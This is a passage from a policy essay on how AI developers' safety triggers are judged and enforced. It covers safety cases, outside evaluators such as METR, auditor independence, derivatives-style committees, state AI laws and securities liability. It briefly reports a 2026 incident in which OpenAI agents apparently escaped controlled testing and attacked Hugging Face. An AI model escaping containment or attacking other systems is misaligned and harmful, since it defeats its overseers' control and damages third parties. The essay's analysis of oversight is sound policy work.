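Readers can see where this argument might fail, which is a large advantage over a bare statement that the safeguards are adequate. Anthropic admits some of the weak points. It does not know whether a novice could get enough help in a short conversation and carry out the plan alone, and it provisionally left most such threats out of its main analysis. The challenge also tested earlier classifiers, which were larger than the deployed ones and were allowed to block more legitimate questions. But Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to accept the argument before the launch.

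OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the requirement earlier. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

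The case would explain how the developer trains the model to behave as intended, confines it and monitors it. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure. A different team member writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to a group of senior leaders that includes a research executive, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run. The board's safety committee can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If somebody discovers a flaw that undermines the case, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every affected run.

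Giving each reviewer a veto makes it easier to stop than to continue. Suppose three reviewers each have an even chance of noticing a fatal flaw, independently of one another. At least one will notice it 87.5 percent of the time, but a majority will notice it only half the time. The real advantage is probably smaller, because the reviewers read the same document. They also work for the company that loses time if they refuse, whereas an oil platform operator has to convince someone who gains nothing from the oil.

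The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not the release of a finished model or its use inside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure it would be enough but thought fully implementing it would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice. By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to release. It acknowledged that these requirements slowed its releases.

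### Who decides that danger has been ruled out

A rule-out trigger shifts the dispute from what counts as "dangerous" to what counts as "ruled out". In the 100-model example, a developer that persuades itself that all 41 ambiguous results are clearly low will stop 8 models, 3 of them dangerous, just as it would have under the weaker pledge. It can reclassify the results one at a time, and each decision may look reasonable. In May 2025, Anthropic used its own judgment both in deciding that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards on Opus 4 and in ruling out the need for ASL-4 safeguards.

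The developer has the same freedom in making the safety case that the trigger requires. The ASL-3 standard requires safeguards that make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. In its report, Anthropic conceded that people could reasonably interpret this phrase in several ways, including stricter ones that would cover unlikely routes to harm or demand near-certainty. It chose to identify the likeliest routes and put significant obstacles in their way, because it thought the stricter readings would impose disproportionate costs. That may be sensible, but Anthropic was choosing the standard it had to meet.

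Safety cases in other industries have gone wrong in this way even when a customer checked them. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, found that the people who prepared and checked the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the case as paperwork and missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. An AI developer that has released several models without a disaster could easily make the same assumption about the next one.

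A precautionary activation can also leave open indefinitely whether a model has reached the threshold. One commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused about the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic merely treated as if it had. Anthropic had abandoned a promise to define the ASL-4 tests in advance, and the commenter wondered whether it had technically kept that promise if Opus 4 had never officially reached ASL-3. A pledge can prevent this ambiguity by applying every duty attached to a threshold to any model that the developer has not ruled out as having reached it.

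### False alarms and the pressure to loosen

Of the 49 models that the strict rule stops, 40 are safe, so about four alarms in five are false. Five alarms in a row will all be false about 36 percent of the time. A company that had gone through five unnecessary delays would understandably suspect that its trigger was too sensitive, even if it was working as intended.

Correct alarms would not restore the company's confidence in a rule-out trigger, because a dangerous model that the company has stopped does no harm and looks much like a safe one from outside. A disaster may reveal a danger that the trigger missed, but after a successful stop the company sees only lost sales. Experience with the trigger therefore tends to push the company toward loosening it.

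The pressure grows as AI improves, because models pass more of the easy tests and developers can place fewer of them clearly below a threshold. If 40 of the 50 safe models in the "clearly low" group became ambiguous, the rule would delay 80 safe models instead of 40. The trigger would then fire for nearly every new model, and the safeguards would become a permanent standard. A trigger that fires this often is tolerable when it requires classifiers and security controls. Anthropic was still running its ASL-3 protections in February 2026, nine months after it activated them for a model that might not have needed them. Such a trigger is harder to tolerate when it requires a pause, and Anthropic stopped requiring pauses before any of its models had reached the higher levels.

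Developers could make false alarms less disruptive without weakening the rule by starting with a milder action. OpenAI's training proposal includes a small version of this. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected training run pauses automatically, so a false alarm delays training only until someone responds. A log can show whether the response came in time. But acknowledging an alert is much easier than showing that it was false, and a tired engineer who receives dozens of alerts a night may learn to acknowledge them all.

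## Letting someone else decide whether the trigger has fired

A developer that applies its own rule-out trigger decides what counts as ruled out, but it could hand all or part of that decision to an outsider. How much this would change depends on the outsider's powers. Suppose the couple worries about the wiring in their new house. The builder might let an electrician inspect it on condition that he keeps his opinion private, or let a surveyor inspect it and publish a report. Or the town might send an inspector who can refuse the certificate required to move in.

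Outsiders can play the same roles for an AI trigger. An observer sees the evidence, a reviewer publishes a judgment on it, and a decider makes a judgment that binds the developer. Only a decider takes over residual control. If a reviewer finds that a trigger has fired, the developer can disagree and release the model anyway.

A reviewer can still change what the developer does by making a false reading more likely to be exposed. In the numerical model of a pledge, continuing was worth 10 and the penalty for a proven breach was 30. A reviewer who raised the chance of proof in the disputed band from 10 to 40 percent would raise the expected penalty from 3 to 12, and the developer would then pause at the trigger as written. Any chance above one in three would be enough. But if the penalty were only 8, the developer would continue even if exposure were certain.

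### When Anthropic's policy requires a review

The most detailed published rules for outside review are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic describes such reviews as an experiment. It must arrange one only if a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic judges to cross the AI research threshold. Redactions count as heavy if an outside researcher could not meaningfully assess the conclusions from the public version. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each make that finding. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version hides too much. The trust may also request a review of any report, whether or not management thinks the model crosses the threshold.

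Anthropic selects the reviewers, after consulting its board and with the trust's approval. They need experience in testing for dangerous abilities and a reason to be candid, so their income and reputation should not depend entirely on AI companies. Neither the reviewing organization nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not be relatives, partners or housemates of Anthropic's staff. Reviewers see everything in the report except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may not reveal trade secrets, but they may criticize the report, the redactions and Anthropic's conduct during the review.

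The chief executive and the scaling officer approve a Risk Report before the reviewers formally receive it, so a reviewer can only criticize their decision afterwards, unless Anthropic has asked for informal comments on a draft. Anthropic intends to move towards finishing the review before the board and the trust consider the report.

A larger problem is that the rule requires a review only after Anthropic has concluded that it crossed the threshold. The economics of auditing suggests checking the conclusion that it has not. Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) studies agreements in which one side sees the outcome and the other must pay for an audit to learn it.

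Suppose a farmer owes a lender 100 after a harvest worth anything from 0 to 200, and only the farmer sees the harvest. If he reports 100 or more, he pays 100, so he gains nothing by lying about the exact figure and the lender has no reason to check. If he reports 60, he pays only 60, so a farmer with a harvest of 150 would gain by reporting 60 unless the lender checks. The lender should therefore audit only the reports that reduce the payment. Ordinary debt works this way, since a lender usually inspects a borrower's books only if the borrower doesn't pay. Townsend also showed that auditing a random selection of these reports can be cheaper than auditing all of them.

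Applying this to AI pledges is an inference. A developer that reports "the threshold has not been crossed" avoids a burden, like the farmer who reports 60, so that is the report to audit. If a false report gains the developer 10 and the penalty for being caught is 30, a regulator would need to audit slightly more than a third of these reports to deter false ones, assuming an audit always exposes them. If an audit exposes them only half the time, it would need to audit more than two-thirds. A report that the threshold has been crossed needs less checking, but may still need some, because a developer about to sell shares may want to impress investors.

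Anthropic has allowed more outside review than its rule requires. METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's February and August 2026 Risk Reports, although Anthropic had not declared the threshold crossed in either. But the rule would have let Anthropic refuse these reviews.

### Evaluators inside the company

METR's reviews show how much an outside review depends on its terms. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

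Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed another part of the August report for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The veto still makes such a review less informative, because readers cannot tell a suppressed review from one that nobody wrote. Dye's developers could hide bad test results for the same reason.

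The terms improved in October, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, reported that the six people on the team have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can question the redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

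Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow investigation | Material for a limited question. SecureBio has this level for the chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Findings that Anthropic approves |
| Wider access | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions that it can challenge publicly |
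| Employee-like access | Internal systems. METR has this level | The same as with wider access |

Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Evaluators who work on site for months come closer to being the well-informed challenger that Maskin and Tirole's reporting game requires. But METR can only publish its challenge, which does not trigger a fine or a pause.

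Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Both companies also choose their own evaluators, which some experts think threatens the evaluators' independence.

### How fast AI speeds up Anthropic's research

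On 5 November METR published the most thorough outside study so far of whether a developer's trigger had been met. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the study began well before the embedded-evaluator arrangement and was separate from it.

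METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of earlier progress in one year. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. This could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

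METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). An outsider with only the released models would have had trouble seeing the change.

METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration AI had caused. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March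 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

These numbers are close to Anthropic's threshold but don't settle whether the company had crossed it. The threshold is twice the pace of progress expected without significant help from AI. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19. If AI caused 80 percent of the extra 9 points, the index would have risen by 11.8 points without it, and the actual pace is 1.6 times that. At the top of METR's interval, 28 points a year, the same calculation gives just over 2. This arithmetic is only illustrative, since the 80 percent is a guess, and the threshold also counts progress that Anthropic expects but has not yet made. Mowshowitz reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, from reading the study and the policy, that Anthropic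 had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic reached the same conclusion five days after METR published.

Outsiders cannot do the calculation properly, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but did not stop METR from stating its main conclusions or listing in general terms what was missing. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was driving the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* noted that McCandlish is also the Responsible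 Scaling Officer, so he shares the final say on Anthropic's risk assessments.

His argument is plausible, and it applies to any trigger based on the pace of research, because the best evidence that a developer has found a way to speed up research is the method itself. For such triggers, the public will probably have to trust a reviewer's judgment.

METR's second publication that day shows what a reviewer can still add. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report, as Brinsa (2026) pointed out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review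 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Nothing in the public version was false, but Anthropic had a close call to make, reported the conclusion that was convenient for it, and left out how close the call was. Only someone who had read both versions and was free to write about them could tell the public, and by the time that happened the models were nearly four months old.

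### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government

Other developers have looser arrangements. OpenAI's framework lets OpenAI decide whether to use outside evaluators, but the company has allowed a reviewer in after an accident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Featured Research* page lists a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved, published on 26 August 2026. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said it had given the British government's AI Security Institute early access and obtained independent assessments from specialist firms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026, pledging to work with external auditors or evaluators.

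The AI Security Institute, unlike METR, is part of a government. It tests models before release by agreement with developers, and in late 2024 it and its American counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It can afford large teams without asking developers for money, but it is not a regulator and cannot stop a release. It publishes only some of its findings, because it also advises the government and gives developers details of weaknesses to fix. It therefore acts mostly as an observer and sometimes as a reviewer. No outside body has the power to decide that a trigger in any of these frameworks has fired.

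### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor may favor the company that hires it in the hope of being hired again. The best experimental evidence on this comes from Gujarat, India, where large polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to change these terms for about half of 473 factories over two years. Under the new terms, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff then repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories, in what the researchers called back-checks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the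 back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. Only 7 percent of their reports showed a violation for particulates (dust and soot from chimneys), while back-checks found that 59 percent of the factories were over the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut it most. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment shows that the package worked but not how much each part contributed.

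Some of this package could work for AI. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their training compute, and a public body could assign evaluators from an approved list. A second team could repeat a random sample of tests, which would expose an evaluator that hadn't tried hard to draw out a model's abilities.

METR avoids the worst feature of the old Gujarat system because it is funded by donations and refuses payment from developers. But it needs access to their models and data, and a developer that disliked its findings could let that access lapse. An evaluator in that position has much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor who wants to keep a client.

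Random assignment of auditors is harder to copy. Gujarat had many auditing firms that could all measure a chimney's emissions, whereas Anthropic's October announcement named only METR, SecureBio and Accenture as its evaluators. If only two or three organizations are qualified to judge a trigger, a developer will know in advance who its evaluator is likely to be.

A back-check works on a chimney because the gas is either above the limit or below it, whoever measures it. A second team can also rerun a biology test, but if the two teams disagree about whether the result amounts to "meaningful" help, neither team's view can be used to judge the other's. Accuracy bonuses would therefore suit only questions that later events answer. For instance, a public body could wait a year and then score an evaluator's forecast of how fast the next three models will improve.

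The factories also faced a regulator that could order them to close, so an honest report of extreme pollution was dangerous to the owner. If an AI evaluator reports honestly that a trigger has fired, the developer may face only some bad publicity.

### A committee whose rulings bind

In finance, outsiders rule on contested triggers in credit default swaps. These contracts work like insurance against a borrower's default. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if a "credit event" occurs, such as a missed payment or a forced restructuring of the debt. Before 2009, each buyer and seller had to settle for themselves whether an event had occurred, so two pairs could reach different answers about the same borrower. Since then, the standard contracts have bound both sides to the rulings of regional Determinations Committees, which were set up by the industry's trade body,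 the International Swaps and Derivatives Association.

In the original design, each committee had 15 voting members, ten from banks that deal in swaps and five from investment firms. Any ruling that a credit event has or has not occurred needs 12 votes. If the committee falls short, the question goes to a panel of outside experts. The committee publishes how each member voted.

Members have obvious conflicts of interest, because they trade the contracts they rule on and do not have to step aside even when they hold large positions. The system relies on members having opposing interests, since a ruling that benefits some firms hurts others. A bank that twists the wording today might also lose from the same interpretation next year.

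The committee for Europe faced its most public dispute over Greece in 2012. Greece was asking private investors to exchange their bonds for new ones with less than half the face value. The European Central Bank had already swapped its own Greek bonds for new ones that were exempt from the losses. On 1 March the committee considered whether this swap had put other bondholders behind the bank in the order of repayment, which could have counted as a credit event, and voted unanimously that it had not. Many investors were angry that a loss of more than half might not trigger the insurance, and some suspected the banks of protecting themselves.

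The committee's reading was defensible, because the exchange was still formally voluntary. On 9 March, after Greece used new legal powers to force the remaining holders to take part, the committee voted unanimously that a restructuring had occurred. Sellers paid about $2.5 billion. As with the pandemic bonds, the wording had delayed the trigger until the loss was beyond dispute, but the sellers had to pay once the committee ruled.

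A similar committee could rule on AI triggers if developers signed a contract that made its rulings binding, but its founders would have to deal with two differences. The swaps committees that rule on credit events work from public information, so traders who dislike a ruling can at least check the facts. An AI committee would have to rule on evidence that developers want to hide from one another. The swaps committees also include both winners and losers from each ruling, whereas a committee of AI developers might have no member who loses when a dangerous model is released. Its members would share an interest in lenient precedents, though rivals might also vote to stop a competitor. A more balanced committee would need seats for people who would bear the harm, such as public health authorities.

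### An agency that can say no

A government could create a body to make this decision, even if developers don't consent. In the essay that proposed waiting periods, Amodei asks for an agency that would set thresholds and could block the training of dangerous models. His five principles also include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. Anthropic's policy also acknowledges that it would probably be best for third parties to determine whose safety arguments are adequate.

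The proposal combines the power to decide with a way to see the evidence, and neither is enough alone. An agency that sees only the developer's summary has formal authority but little real authority, like a board that depends on its staff. Embedded evaluators could give it the information. They would also have less to fear from the developer, which could hardly expect the agency's permission to train its next model if it shut them out. Some new laws already require outside audits, but an auditor's report does not by itself block anything. An agency could refuse a model without proving anything in court.

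Critics of the October arrangement doubt that there are enough people to do the work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier lab, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He would treat METR's work as a pilot. Six people will miss things, but the shortage may be less severe than it sounds. METR's study took about 27 person-weeks. Repeating it every quarter at six companies would take about 660 person-weeks a year, or roughly 15 full-time staff. That covers a single question, and a full set of biological, cyber and security assessments might need ten times as many people. A government could pay for them but might struggle to hire them at public salaries, since the developers want the same people.

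That competition for staff can also lead to capture, in which the overseer comes to serve the company it oversees. Anthropic's rules for reviewers exclude anyone with shares in the company or a partner who works there, but they don't cover someone who hopes to work there next year. A ban on taking such jobs for a few years would help, but it would make the work less attractive to experts who are already scarce. Evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff may also come to share their assumptions, even if they aren't seeking a job there.

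An agency may also refuse too often, because everyone will know whom to blame if it approves a model that helps to start an epidemic, while patients will never know if it blocks a model that would have sped up the search for their cure. A government that wants its own companies to lead the world may instead press the agency to refuse too rarely.

The hardest objection is that an outsider faces the same scientific uncertainty as the developer. METR knew almost everything Anthropic knew, but its staff still disagreed, and their understanding of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times during the study. Both METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to fit the evidence together, so a better-informed decider would not have had a clear answer either.

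An agency with the same test results might still have decided differently. A developer that profits from release has a reason to treat ambiguous results as reassuring, while an agency would have to weigh the risk of releasing a dangerous model against the risk of delaying a safe one. The tests cannot settle that choice because it depends on how much harm the public is willing to risk for how much benefit, and a developer has no better claim to make it than anyone else.

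## Legal liability, priced exits and limits on amendment

An agency that could refuse a model would have to judge the danger itself. American states have so far taken a more modest approach, letting each developer write its own safety framework and then holding the developer legally accountable for what it wrote.

### What the laws let outsiders prove

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the developer's compliance with its framework, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It protects safety staff who see evidence of danger and report it to the authorities. Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's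 to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened the bill and dropped liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments replaced the ban with documentation requirements. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three state laws are about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

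The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk and send the Commission their framework and a report on each covered model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

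| Law | What outsiders can prove more easily | What remains open to interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | That a framework is missing, that the developer skipped a definite step in it, or that it lied about compliance | Whether a vague trigger has fired |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, from 2027 | The same |
| Illinois's SB 315 | That an outside auditor found a departure from the framework | How the auditor should read vague terms |
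| EU code of practice | That the company's own measurements put a model above a level it had defined | Whether the level was in the right place, and whether the safeguards are adequate |

The penalties differ greatly in size. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A penalty of 3% of that revenue would be about $1 billion, while California's maximum of $1 million is about 12 minutes' revenue. In the numerical model of a pledge, the developer paused only when the penalty was several times the gain from continuing. California's penalty is far below that level unless the state can count a great many violations.

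The rule against misleading statements may be more useful because it covers a developer's omissions. Anthropic's public report in August did not indicate how close the company's private estimate was to the AI research threshold. But the central estimate was below the threshold, so the good-faith exemption would probably have protected Anthropic.

### The first disputes

In February 2026 the watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The law had made OpenAI's framework binding, and the group argued that, because OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, the framework required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI's first defense was that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, and it did not believe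 that this one could.

California's first lawsuit over AI agents that attack other companies avoided this problem. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, but that in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, it missed or ignored signs that they had escaped.

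Both older statutes help the state. A nuisance claim depends on the danger, so OpenAI cannot defeat it by showing that its framework allowed what it did. The deception claim compares a public assurance with an attack whose victim kept records. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* quoted the attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying that the attack was one of 80 known incidents.

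The state still needs evidence from inside the company. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, as it announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had not answered the office's detailed questions by the time the state sued, according to the office's account in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

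The allegations are unproven. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major lab had found, and pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published since. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits they produced. If the state wins such an order, a court will have to decide what counts as safe testing, which no court has done under a voluntary framework.

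### The reward for vague wording

A developer that is liable for breaking its own framework has a reason to write one that is hard to break. The numerical model shows how much it can gain by doing so. As before, the developer has pledged to pause at 0.6, gains 10 by continuing, and loses 30 if a breach is proven. Suppose it also chooses the wording, which sets the width of the disputed band where outsiders can prove a breach only one time in ten.

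| Wording | Developer's average payoff with no legal penalty | Average payoff with a penalty of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Precise, with no disputed band | 10 | 6 |
| Disputed band from 0.6 to 0.8 | 10 | 7.4 |
| Vague everywhere above 0.6 | 10 | 8.8 |

Without a penalty, the developer always continues, so it does not care how it words the pledge. With a penalty, precise wording makes it pause in four cases out of ten, while vague wording lets it always continue and pay an average of 1.2 in penalties. A law that relies entirely on the developer's own wording may therefore affect how the developer writes its pledge more than whether it pauses.

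Some forces work against vague wording. Once a statute applies, a judge can interpret a vague term, so the developer no longer decides alone what it means. The Akorn case showed that a court can enforce vague wording if the evidence is extreme and somebody has enough at stake to sue. The law can also set a minimum of precision, as the European code does by requiring measurable levels of risk. A precise framework may also attract customers.

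Changes to developers' frameworks only partly support the prediction. Anthropic replaced many of its specific terms in October 2024 and, in March 2025, dropped its promise to define tests in advance. Both changes came before California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, so the law cannot have caused them, although developers had been watching earlier bills. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, which fits the theory better. But the same rewrite added duties that are easy to check, such as a Risk Report every three to six months, and the company gave other reasons for dropping the pause. In July 2026 it made its AI research trigger harder to meet, but it also made the trigger easier to audit, which a developer that wanted only vagueness would not have done.

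OpenAI's record is shorter. It used the weaker word "may" when it described its safety review in November 2026, but that was in a blog post rather than a framework, and one word is not much evidence.

Developers can also respond by writing two documents. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the Californian law, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that could go further. The company can then make ambitious promises in the voluntary policy without being liable for them under the legal duty to follow the compliance framework, but the public loses the chance to enforce those promises. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk still applies to both documents.

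### Evidence without power

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a similar gap between documents and conduct. An AI company chooses how open to be to auditing and how much to spend on reducing harm. A customer will buy only if the company reaches a minimum level of openness, such as one required for certification. After buying, the customer decides how closely to monitor the system, knowing that switching suppliers would be expensive. If harm occurs, a regulator can punish the company only if there is usable evidence, which openness and monitoring both make more likely.

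The company does no more than meet the minimum, because more openness would cost money and help the regulator without increasing sales. Customers who cannot easily leave gain little from finding faults, so they monitor less, evidence becomes scarcer, and the company has less reason to prevent harm. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, meaning that the company satisfies the visible requirement but does less about the harm than would be best for society.

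In the worked example, harm occurs 60 percent of the time if the company does nothing, and preventing all of it would be best for society.

| Setting | Reduction in the chance of harm (percentage points) | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Switching is expensive, no independent audits | 23 | 37 percent |
| Switching is cheaper, no independent audits | 33 | 27 percent |
| Switching is cheaper, strong independent audits | 60 | 0 |

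Independent audits are the strongest single remedy in the model because they produce evidence that the company does not control. In the example, they eliminate the harm even if switching is expensive, provided they raise the company's exposure to enforcement by about 0.42 or more on a scale where 1 means certain detection.

However, their effect depends on the penalty, because the company's spending on prevention is proportional to its exposure multiplied by the penalty. The example sets the penalty at 1. If it were 0.5, the total exposure required would be 1.2, so even certain detection would not be enough. If it were zero, no amount of evidence would have any effect. The paper concludes that accountability "requires both verifiability and power to act on what is verified".

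Applying this model to safety frameworks is an inference that treats the duty to publish a framework as the equivalent of the customer's minimum requirement. It suggests that developers will publish what SB 53 requires and that outside reviews such as METR's will have limited force while penalties remain small. The model also leaves out the hardest feature of AI triggers by assuming that everyone knows how risky the system is, so that evidence is needed only after harm has occurred. It covers one company over one period, which excludes races between companies and the effects of reputation, and its numbers are illustrative. Burnat and Davidson also warn that auditing can itself become ceremonial if the auditors are captured or cannot publish.

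Two of their other remedies, compulsory incident reports and liability tied directly to harm, would give a company a reason to be careful even if its documents were vague. Neither helps much against a one-time catastrophe, because the company may be unable to pay for it.

### A prospectus as a safety statement

Securities law checks one of these triggers more strictly than any AI law does, although nobody designed it to do so. Anthropic had to describe its AI research threshold in its prospectus to investors who would lose money if the description misled them.

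Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers in a public offering can sue if the registration statement misstated something important or left out a fact needed to keep it from misleading. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The company's directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so several parties with money at stake have a reason to question the wording. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states, as every prospectus does, that no regulator has judged its accuracy.

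The possible damages are far larger than California's penalty. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83. If a misleading statement was discovered and the price fell to $60, buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion in total, less any part of the fall that the company could attribute to other causes.

American courts have also held that a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Anthropic avoided that risk in its first amendment by admitting that it had already missed an acceleration in its research. The second amendment declared the threshold met. Zinner compared the versions and found that it also deleted the statement that the company had designated no current model as exceeding the threshold. Regulators may have prompted some of these changes. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains that staff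 of the Securities and Exchange Commission often ask a company to expand its account of the risks before an offering, but that many revisions have other causes. Whatever the reason, Anthropic disclosed more about the trigger in 16 days of preparing to sell shares than its policy required.

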